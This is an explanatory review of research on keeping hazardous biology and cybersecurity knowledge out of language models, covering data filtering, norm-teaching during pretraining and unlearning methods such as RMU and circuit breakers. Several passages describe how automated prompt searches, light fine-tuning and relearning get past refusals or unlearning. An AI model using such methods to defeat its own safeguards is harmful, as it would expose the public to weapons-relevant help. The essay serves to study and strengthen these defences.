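# Keeping Language Models Ignorant of Hazards or Teaching Them Hazards with Restraint

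## Dangerous knowledge in language models and two ways to handle it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by using patterns it has learned from an enormous body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The same abilities that make them useful to a virologist or a computer-security team could also help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

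A developer in that position can try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model, or can let the model learn it together with norms about its use. These options correspond to two kinds of safety claim described in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The first is that the system lacks the dangerous capability, and the second is that it has the capability but is safe anyway.

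### How a model comes to know things, and to refuse

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from the internet, and the model predicts at each point what comes next. After a wrong prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Nobody enters facts directly, but a model trained to predict the next word of thousands of virology papers ends up with weights from which much of the virology can be recovered, because encoding it improves the predictions. Saying that a model "knows" something means that, with a suitable prompt, it produces the right answer more often than guessing would.

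Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a much smaller dataset, teaches it how to respond. Developers train the model on sample conversations, or have people rate its answers and reward the kind that people rate well. Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning that trains the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals until it declines such requests in general.

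That procedure need not remove the virology from the model's weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens by citing Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that remain underneath. A small experiment in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this. The researchers altered one biology question and one cybersecurity question until Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters, refused to answer. They then ran an automated search for prompts that would get past the refusal, which drew out the correct answers in fewer than 50 steps. The experiment covered only two questions, but the answers must have come from knowledge still in the model.

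Refusals can also weaken without any attacker. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave models ordinary safety training, after which all of them refused nearly every harmful request. They then trained the models a little further on school mathematics problems, and the conventionally pretrained model complied with harmful requests almost four times as often as before. So a model's current refusals are poor evidence of whether it contains dangerous knowledge.

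### Knowledge and propensity

Most adults know a fair number of insults that they never use. A teacher who hears no swearing in class learns something about the pupils' manners, but not which swear words they know. A child who has never heard a particular slur cannot say it, but may be quite willing to be cruel with other words.

The same distinction holds for models. Knowledge is what a model can state or do, and propensity is what it tends to do when asked. O'Brien and colleagues count as knowledge the precise scientific and engineering facts that a model learns from a small part of its training text. They count toxic language and a readiness to attempt whatever a user requests as propensity, since neither depends on exact facts. They suspect that filtering works on knowledge but not on propensity.

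Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate work and serious harm. Viral vectors, viruses that researchers modify to carry genes into cells, are a basis of gene therapy, but Li and colleagues list them among the subjects that could help someone make a weapon.

### Filtering, unlearning and the teaching of norms

Data filtering removes selected documents, or selected words within documents, from a model's data before training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes at least a basic form of it as part of the safety process at most leading laboratories. But filtering practices vary widely, so a company's statement that it filters data does not show that its model lacks dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists the removal of duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection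 tailored to individual harms for the future. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed large developers' public statements in 2025 and found none that explained precisely what the company had filtered, how much, or how successfully.

Unlearning changes the weights of a model that has already learned dangerous material so that the model no longer shows that knowledge. The developer has to specify which knowledge to remove (the forget domain) and which to keep (the retain domain), usually by supplying a set of texts for each. Training then disrupts the model's internal processing of the forget texts while keeping its processing of the retain texts steady. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses specialist papers and documents on biosecurity and cybersecurity as the forget set and Wikipedia articles as the retain set.

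Refusal training reduces a model's propensity to share hazardous knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. Because later training can weaken this restraint, some researchers have started earlier. Maini and colleagues teach the norms during pretraining by rewriting material on harmful subjects to explain the dangers and ethics involved, a method they call recontextualisation. Research on this approach is still at an early stage, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) examines when in pretraining such material helps most.

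### Who can change the model

How much protection any of these methods gives depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own machines, and outsiders send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can screen inputs and outputs, close suspicious accounts, and fix a weakness for every user at once. Some companies rely heavily on these outer safeguards. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 safeguards* compared how models handle biological tasks and found that, in nearly all the models except Grok 4.6, refusals depended more on moderation around the model than on the model's own behaviour.

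An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The outer layer stays with the developer, because someone who runs the model at home has no reason to install a filter on his own use. Refusals do come with the download, but the new owner can retrain the weights that produce them, and Bengio and colleagues describe refusals as much easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a closed one. The developer also cannot take a release back, because hosting sites can delete only their own copies.

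This is why filtering appeals most to people who release open models. An outsider can remove a model's refusals with a modest amount of training, because the model still has the knowledge. If the knowledge was filtered out, the outsider must find the missing material and teach it to the model, which is called relearning. Tamper resistance is the effort needed to undo a safeguard by changing the model itself.

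Closed models share some of the risks of open ones. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through their service, which a determined customer can use to weaken refusals. The company can still apply unlearning after the fine-tuning and before it serves the altered model, as Li and colleagues suggest. Thieves could also steal a closed model's weights and release them, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. Bengio and colleagues also estimate that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a downloadable model may well soon be able to do whatever a closed model can do today.

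### What the tests measure

Most experiments on dangerous biological knowledge use a single test, WMDP-Bio. It is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues built with specialists in biology, chemistry and computer security for over $200,000. The first version had 4,157 questions across the three fields, and the conference version, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), has 3,668, of which 1,273 are about biology. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, from 2026, still lists the test, next to a separate virology test.

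The questions are a proxy because publishing real weapons questions would itself be dangerous. The experts instead wrote about knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it, and then discarded whatever looked sensitive. One question asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses copy themselves, which is textbook material. To check that the harmless questions track the harmful ones, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public test, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones, but both sets were multiple choice, so the result doesn't show that either measures the practical ability to make a weapon.

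A low score on WMDP-Bio suggests that a model lacks knowledge it would need to help. A high score is much weaker evidence that it could help, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a workable sequence of steps, and the test does not cover skills such as reading laboratory images or operating software tools. The score also does not measure willingness, since a model that refuses every dangerous request in conversation can still answer multiple-choice questions correctly.

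WMDP-Bio scores can also overstate what a model knows about biology, because many of the questions can be guessed. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the test right. When they showed three other language models the answer options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, almost a third of the test. O'Brien's team removed those and kept the remaining 868 as a "robust" version. Their own unfiltered model scored 73% on the guessable questions and 43% on the rest. They also prepared a version of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options together and has to assign a likelihood to each answer separately. A score in the forties on the original test may therefore reflect test-taking skill and hardly any knowledge of biology, so the 25% expected from random guessing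 is a misleading baseline for ignorance.

Propensity requires different measures, such as the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. Researchers take a standard list of such requests, sometimes wrap them in a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals), and have a judge, often another language model, decide which replies count as compliance. The rate therefore depends on the list and the judge. Unless the judge checks whether instructions would work, useless ones count as compliance just as working ones do.

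A model that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate but be useless, so researchers also measure over-refusal, which is how often a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Maini and colleagues test this with 300 harmless requests on controversial subjects, and count both partial and full refusals. Doing well on both measures is hard. In 2026 xAI reported results from a LatchBio test that scores models on refusing disguised hazards and on completing routine biological work. Only one system, xAI's own Grok 4.6, scored above 50% on both.

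### The dispute

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a post by the research group behind the filtering study of the same name, argues for ignorance on the grounds that even a fully jailbroken model is little help with a bomb if it does not know how to make one. Every method that leaves the knowledge in place relies on safeguards that must withstand everyone who ever tries to bypass them, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix those safeguards after release.

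Maini and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a model that has never seen harmful material has not learned how to respond to it, and that deleting such material also removes valuable history and science. Many harms, such as harassment and fraud, require no rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues, who favor filtering, concede that their filtered models could use dangerous information once someone put it in the prompt. This is another argument for teaching, because any restraint the model has must then come from something other than ignorance.

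The two camps are closer in practice than these statements suggest. Maini's team also filters data, and O'Brien's team recommends filtering as one of several layers of defence. When a filter finds a dangerous document, however, O'Brien's team discards it and Maini's team rewrites it. O'Brien's team was concerned with specialist biology and Maini's team with a broad range of harmful requests, so some of their disagreement may disappear once each claim is limited to the kind of harm it concerns. Other researchers would keep the document and either label it or confine what the model learns from it to a removable part of the weights.

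Maini and colleagues model their method on how children are brought up. Children start out in sheltered surroundings, later have violence and injustice explained to them in a classroom, and learn to turn down bad company. Schools have faced a similar choice for decades in teaching about sex and drugs. Abstinence-only programmes present abstinence as the only acceptable choice and omit or disparage ways of reducing risk, while comprehensive programmes teach both abstinence and risk reduction. Unlike most analogies in this field, this one comes with a long record of trials, though it is unclear how far results from teenagers apply to software.

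## The case for filtering dangerous material out of training data

A model that never learned something cannot be talked into revealing it. Refusals, monitoring and unlearning all start from a model that already has the knowledge. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that developers who rely on these methods must keep patching as attackers find new ways through. Filtering happens once, before training. O'Brien and colleagues add that filtering could support a simpler safety argument. If a model stays ignorant even when people try to retrain it, its developer can argue that the model is unable to help.

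Filtering works only if developers can find the dangerous text among hundreds of millions of documents and the model can't piece the same knowledge together from what remains. The filter also has to leave enough legitimate science for the model to be worth using.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues published a detailed account of a filter they built to keep a model ignorant of the biology tested by WMDP-Bio. They had a language model extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents that the test's makers had collected as examples of text a model should forget. A simple program then searched all the training data for the terms on this blocklist. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set.

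The pipeline sends the remaining documents to a classifier, a small language model that estimates the probability that each one is hazardous, and discards those above a chosen threshold. O'Brien's team trained the classifier on 198,184 examples, including hazardous documents and ordinary biology that experts had labelled. Because the word search had already cleared most of the data, the classifier needed only 0.83% as much computation as training the main model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

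The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The last 50 billion came from a separate set with more instructional and specialist text. One model trained on everything. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document with two blocked terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main data and 9.36% of those in the final set. The "weak filter" model used the same filtered main data, but in the final set the classifier checked the documents flagged by the word search and classified nearly half as harmless, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. If the proportion is similar in the main data, the strong filter discards millions of harmless documents from a corpus of several hundred million.

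Researchers describe such errors with two measures. Recall is the share of dangerous documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of caught documents that are dangerous. If 20 documents in a collection of 1,000 are dangerous, a strict filter might remove 90 documents, 19 of them dangerous, for a recall of 95% and a precision of only 21%. It misses one dangerous document and removes 71 harmless ones. A lenient filter might remove 20 documents, 15 of them dangerous, for a recall and precision of 75%. It misses five dangerous documents but removes only five harmless ones. Developers can trade recall for precision by changing the classifier's threshold, but raising both at once requires a better classifier. O'Brien's team chose to over-filter, accepting the loss of more harmless documents in order to catch more dangerous ones.

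Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the target subject. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the version of WMDP-Bio in which the model rates each answer separately, and below the unfiltered model on the 868 multiple-choice questions that are hard to guess. Circuit breaking, an unlearning technique that scrambles a trained model's processing of dangerous text, lowered that score further. When the team tried to draw out answers with special prompts, filtering worked better than circuit breaking against text designed by an automated search, but worse against prompts that opened with 16 solved example questions.

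The researchers also gave the models standard tests of common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects, and saw no apparent net loss outside biology. The academic test, MMLU, covers 57 subjects. They scored its high-school and college biology questions separately as a measure of harmless biology, and left virology and medical genetics out of both scores because these overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means neither score would fall if the filter had made the model useless to a well-intentioned virologist.

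O'Brien's team also tested whether false knowledge would protect better than none. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents with errors in them, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This didn't work, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test, possibly because biology-like text helped them exploit patterns in the questions. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success in *DETER*, where they interspersed ordinary training on filtered data with training the model to predict the unwanted subject badly. This made the subject harder to teach the model later.

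### Filtering single words

A document filter has to keep or discard each page whole, although a long article on the history of farming may have only two sentences about anthrax. Discarding the article loses a lot of harmless history, but keeping it leaves those two sentences in the training data. Even short passages can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

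They therefore filter token by token, using a classifier that marks the unwanted tokens within each document. Rathi and Radford compared two ways to stop the marked tokens from adjusting the model's weights:

- With loss masking, the marked tokens stay in the text, but the training procedure ignores the model's errors in predicting them. The model still has them as context when it predicts the harmless words that follow. The sentence stays coherent, but the model may learn something about the unwanted words from their surroundings.
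- With removal, a placeholder that means "hidden" takes the place of each marked token, and the procedure ignores errors there as well. The model never receives the unwanted words at all, but it has to learn from sentences with holes in them.

Their models were too small to have any dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in. They wanted to train a model that knew little medicine but as much biology as one trained on unfiltered data. They first trained models of 521 million parameters with 3% to 50% of the tokens filtered out. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering reduced knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

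They then trained models of increasing size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss on medical articles. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a high loss on medical articles indicates little medical knowledge. The slowdown is the computation used to train a filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the largest models, it was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

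The slowdown also grew with model size, which may be the most encouraging result for advocates of filtering, since the models that worry people are far larger than these. The exact figure of 7,000 deserves some caution because it appears to depend on extending a trend line beyond its data. The models in the experiment spanned about two orders of magnitude in computation, so an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the largest one's computation would be smaller than any that Rathi and Radford trained. The filtered models also kept getting better at predicting medical text as they grew, only more slowly. And the figure describes training on the filtered data, while someone who fine-tunes the finished model on medical text faces a much smaller obstacle.

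Loss is a somewhat unfair measure here because loss masking acts on it directly, so Rathi and Radford also gave their largest models exam questions. The filtered models scored around chance on Indian medical entrance exams and on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, but their scores in biology, other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably drop. Models trained with token filtering also answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, while document filtering had a milder effect.

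### Anthropic's experiment with weapons-related text

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to filter out information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on unfiltered data and the other on the same number of documents left after filtering, and tested both on WMDP questions.

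Filtering lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing gives 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the drop is unlikely to be noise. But even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of weapons, and filtering left most of it in place. Some of the 8.7 points may have come from questions that a model can guess without such knowledge, in which case filtering removed more than a third of the knowledge.

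The result looks weak compared with O'Brien's models, which scored no better than chance on one version of the biology test, but the two teams filtered differently. O'Brien's team discarded about one document in twelve without much regard for precision. Chen's team chose a threshold that caused no significant drop on any of their tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or natural science. Filtering more aggressively mainly hurt performance on harmless chemistry and biology.

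The team built classifiers using six methods, ranging from a list of suspicious names to a large model with written instructions on what counts as harmful. There was no existing collection of labelled documents to test them on, so the team had a language model write one. The large model with instructions did best on these artificial documents, with an F1 score (a single number that combines precision and recall) of 0.96 out of 1. It was too expensive to run on the full dataset, so the team instead used a much smaller model that they had trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

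They then added the large model as a second check on the small model's decisions. Oddly, language models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained with no filter at all. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents on which the large model had done well. They also read samples of what their chosen filter had flagged and found that the matches were correct, but this check can only confirm precision, because the sample excludes documents the filter missed.

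### What developers disclose

Developers still publish little about how much weapons knowledge their filters remove. OpenAI was fairly specific in 2025 when it released an open-weight model, saying it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI has been vaguer about GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable closed model that it released in September 2026. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the European Union's AI Act, describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". The summary lists measures to keep out illegal content, which may include keyword rules and classifiers, but it doesn't mention weapons or biology. The training data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that one purpose of the company's data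 processing pipeline is to reduce personal information.

Anthropic is similarly brief, despite its own research on the subject. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says its training data went through several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification", but does not specify what the classifiers were meant to detect. Rathi and Radford cite earlier reports from companies including Google and Meta as examples of basic filtering.

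Anthropic's card strongly suggests that the company does not rely on filtering. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with the same weights. Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards that block risky tasks in biology and computer security, and Anthropic relaxes some of them in Mythos for organisations and people it has vetted. Anthropic may have removed some material from the training data, but it does not claim that the model is ignorant. As a precaution, it treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. The protections it lists in response include classifiers that monitor conversations, access controls and security against theft of the weights, but not data filtering.

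Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly afford this kind of filtering but say little about their training data, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright concerns. This secrecy makes it hard to learn from their experience. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often don't report how much data they filtered or how much computation it took, so nobody can compare their methods precisely. This secrecy also matters for decisions about release, because some developers have cited filtering to justify publishing their weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

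### Mistakes, lost science and small models

Any filter will miss some documents. Bengio and colleagues point out that web text comes in many languages, that filters can carry cultural biases, and that whether a text is harmful depends on its context. A description of how a virus attaches to human cells could be part of a vaccine study or a plan to cause harm, and the words may be identical. Such misses matter more with larger models, because they can learn a fact from fewer examples.

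Advocates of filtering think engineering can solve this problem. O'Brien and colleagues expect classifiers to improve. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier works well if the developer lowers the threshold, accepts the loss of more harmless text and has enough computation for pretraining. This is only a partial answer, because lowering the threshold raises recall but reduces precision, so the filter removes even more legitimate science.

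Better classifiers would not help if a model can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless sources, and something similar does happen with image generators. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that 16.6% of the pictures they produced were unsafe, even though they were trained on collections in which a safety filter had found no unsafe images. A much stricter filter, which discarded a further 14.7% of the collection, reduced the figure only to 13.6%. The paper concludes that the generators were combining elements of individually safe images. A violent picture may need little more than a person, a knife and the colour red, whereas a laboratory protocol depends on exact quantities and conditions that nobody can guess by combining general ideas. The result is therefore weaker evidence against filtering specialist facts than against filtering broad categories of content. Still, a model that reasons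 well might derive some missing steps from ordinary textbooks, and the filtering experiments could not have detected this because they used small models.

The harm to legitimate work is a harder objection to answer, because much of what a filter removes is dual-use. Under an arrangement like Anthropic's for Mythos, a company can unlock biology for a vetted researcher only if the model has learned it, which thorough filtering would prevent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could keep the sensitive literature in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users, since filtered models can still use documents they are given. This might help a scientist who needs to look up particular facts. It is less clear how well a model that had never studied virology would reason about a stack of virology papers. O'Brien's test of the idea was easy, because the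 answer to each question was in the abstract supplied with it.

*Position* (2026), subtitled "The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit", makes a political objection to filtering. Keyword filters can remove a historical event from a model's knowledge as easily as a pathogen, and classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. Filtering is attractive against weapons because users can't recover the missing material with a clever prompt, but that would also make it effective for censorship. Researchers who filter weapons knowledge can't prevent others from copying their methods. Developers could at least publish which subjects they filter, which would make deliberate gaps in a model's knowledge of politics or history easier to recognise. Shared filters, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a priority for biological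 and chemical security, would also be easier for outsiders to inspect than each company's private ones.

The public experiments used small models and substitutes for dangerous subjects. O'Brien's team stopped training when their unfiltered model reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio. Reflection's open-weight model Beam, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, has about 70 times as many parameters as the O'Brien team's model and trained on 43 times as many tokens. Rathi and Radford had to train on web pages selected for educational content, because even their largest models learned too little medicine from the ordinary selection to do well on the tests.

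Some evidence from protein language models suggests that filtering remains effective as models get larger. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences as chatbots learn from text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models became worse at predicting the structure of viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, while their performance on other proteins largely held up. The decline was greatest for viruses that infect humans and grew with model size, although a little fine-tuning could reverse it.

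Two different kinds of model therefore show the same trend. But viral proteins and medicine are both large, fairly well-defined subjects, so a filter that misses a few examples still removes nearly all of the material. Knowledge of how to build a weapon is scarcer, and a few missed documents could contain much of the important information. Anthropic's filter had the most realistic target of the four, and in the company's published result, it reduced the model's above-chance score by a third.

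## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model that has already learned it

If a developer finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model, filtering it out means training a new model from scratch, which is usually too expensive. Unlearning works on the existing model and needs far fewer labels than filtering, which requires classifying every document in the training data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed skills almost completely with labelled examples that amounted to less than 0.01% of the data.

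Unlearning also leaves the developer with two models, the original and the altered one. Li and colleagues propose serving the altered model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals.

### Running the training backwards

The simplest way to unlearn a text is gradient ascent, which reverses pretraining by making the text's words less probable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this soon ruins the whole model. The updates to the weights don't shrink once the model has stopped predicting the unwanted text, so the weights keep changing until the model produces gibberish.

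Their alternative, negative preference optimisation, adapts a fine-tuning method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. It drops the better answers and treats the forget texts as the worse ones. For each text, the procedure computes a ratio *r*, the probability that the model now gives the text divided by the probability that the original model gave it. It then minimises this loss:

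(2/β) × log(1 + *r*^β)

As *r* approaches zero, the loss flattens out and the updates to the model shrink. The setting β controls how quickly this happens, and with β close to zero the method becomes gradient ascent again. Zhang's team tested the method on a model that had learned the biographies of 200 invented authors. Earlier methods struggled to remove 10% of this material, while the new one gave reasonable results when removing 50%.

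### Scrambling the model's activations

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer passes the next a long list of numbers, called activations, that encode what the model has worked out so far. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues published alongside WMDP, changes these activations directly. It works as follows:

1. The developer collects forget texts and retain texts. For biology, Li's team used research papers as the forget texts and Wikipedia articles as the retain texts.
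2. The developer chooses a fairly early layer and draws a random direction, **u**, which stays fixed throughout training.
3. For each token of a forget text, the first term of the loss measures the squared distance between the model's activation at that layer and *c***u**, where *c* is a scaling constant. Reducing this distance drives the activations on dangerous text towards a single large, meaningless vector.
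4. For each token of a retain text, the second term measures the squared distance between the model's activation and the one that an unaltered copy of the model produces. Reducing it keeps the processing of harmless text in place.
5. Training adjusts the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce the total:

‖new activation on forget text − *c***u**‖² + α × ‖new activation on retain text − original activation‖²

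The constant α sets the weight given to preserving harmless knowledge relative to destroying dangerous knowledge. When the model processes dangerous text, its later layers then receive activations they cannot use. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. The paper also finds that RMU works less well when applied to the middle and later layers.

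RMU lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Yi-34B from 75.3% to 30.7%, while its MMLU score fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. An automated prompt search quickly got past the original model's refusals, but it still got gibberish from the RMU-treated model after 2,500 steps.

RMU is less precise than the overall MMLU score suggests. A smaller model, Zephyr-7B, kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single word from the forget texts in a harmless question can be enough to disrupt the model's answer. For example, the model might fail to answer a question about a hospital's history because the question names a pathogen.

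Circuit breaking is closely related to RMU. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) dropped the random target, which needs a lot of tuning, and trained the model to make its activations on harmful text orthogonal (at right angles) to the original ones. The loss is the cosine similarity of the new and original activations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. Negative values count as zero, so this term has no effect once the activations are orthogonal. A second term preserves the activations on harmless text, as in RMU. Training starts with nearly all the weight on the first term and ends with the two weighted equally.

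Zou's team targeted harmful answers in general rather than one subject. They trained on harmful answers with the requests removed, because a request might have triggered the model's refusal and left the processing that produces harmful answers unchanged. Across ten tests, nine of which included an attack, the average attack success rate against Llama-3-8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of general ability. None of these attacks involved training the model further.

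### Why the edits may be shallow

Li and colleagues themselves wrote that RMU may hide knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers. The leading explanation is that fine-tuning adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain, as Jain, Kirk and colleagues argue in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023).

To test this, the researchers needed models whose abilities they knew exactly, so they built small ones that counted how often a given symbol appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count a different symbol. The models seemed to lose the original skill, but it returned after a few steps of retraining, or when the researchers deleted a few weights or neurons. A probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, could still recover the original answers. Experiments on language models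 trained on short children's stories supported the same conclusion.

Symbol counting is very different from virology, and Jain's team studied ordinary fine-tuning rather than unlearning. But tests on unlearned models point the same way. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained such models on some of the facts they had supposedly lost, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88% of its original level. The retraining had not supplied those facts, so they must have remained in the weights.

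Deeb and Roger also suggest that unlearning looks more robust than it is when the model learned the facts in a late round of fine-tuning rather than in pretraining. The model in Zhang's test learned about the invented authors that way, so the result may be weak evidence about removing weapons knowledge learned in pretraining.

Lee and colleagues tested what would happen if unlearning made a model's outputs match those of a model that had never learned the material. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same size on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until their outputs were almost identical in both languages. When they taught both models Korean afterward, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because its weights still held much of what it had learned before, despite the change in its outputs.

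Some evidence suggests that unlearning does more than put a wrapper around intact knowledge. Probes that Li and colleagues trained on every layer of their RMU models did only slightly better than chance, though such simple probes can miss knowledge stored in a more complicated form. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, attributes about 71% of the lost biology score and 45% of the lost cybersecurity score to a reversible surface disruption; the rest of the knowledge was not recovered. In the discussion of another informal post, *Unlearning needs to be more selective progress report*, the researcher describes a more selective technique that cut a model's WMDP accuracy from 40% to 28% while hardly affecting its performance on ordinary web text. One kind of further training did very little to reverse the drop.

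These exceptions are partial, and two of them come from informal work. Together with Deeb and Roger's result, they suggest that unlearning does some lasting damage to the targeted knowledge but leaves most of it recoverable. This may be acceptable for a closed model, which is the kind Li's team designed RMU for. With an open-weight model, anyone can often bring the knowledge back with a little retraining.

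### Training a fresh model on the unlearned one

If the knowledge survives in the old weights, a developer could move the model's behaviour into new ones. Distillation does this by training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies already use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models. Lee and colleagues first applied unlearning to a model, then trained a student with random starting weights to match its predictions. The unlearned teacher's outputs contained almost no Korean, so the student had very little Korean to learn from.

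They tried this with Korean and with arithmetic, where the models were to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. In both cases the students relearned the missing skill much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. A student's resistance to relearning depended on the quality of its teacher. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher had 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a teacher made with another method. The RMU student was also less resistant to relearning.

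Training a student from scratch uses much of the computation that unlearning was meant to save. To use less, Lee's team mixed random noise into the unlearned model's weights, then repaired the damage by distillation. More noise made the lost skill harder to relearn, but the repair took longer. At the strongest setting, the model was as robust as one trained on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% as much computation.

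That is a modest saving, and Korean made up half of the training data, so it was a much larger and more distinct target than weapons knowledge. The team's more realistic test used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. The noise-and-repair method slowed relearning in every case. It also lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A large developer could train for longer, but the team did not test whether that would remove the penalty.

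The method is most attractive to a company that plans to distil a model anyway, because unlearning beforehand adds little to the cost. However, it protects only the student, since the larger model would still hold the knowledge in its weights.

### Testing whether the knowledge has gone

Most of the results above rely on a model getting questions wrong. An unlearned model that scores close to 25% on WMDP-Bio may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it but be unable to use it to answer multiple-choice questions.

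In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions and had unlearned versions of Qwen2.5-14B write their own answers. The RMU version answered only 8.4% of the questions correctly, but 13.8% of its responses contained what at least one of three AI judges considered actionable hazardous information, such as procedures, quantities or materials. The version unlearned with negative preference optimisation answered 2.5% correctly and gave such information in 16.9% of its responses. On the 142 questions whose correct answers were themselves actionable, the share of responses judged actionable rose to nearly 39% for both methods, compared with 88.7% for the original model.

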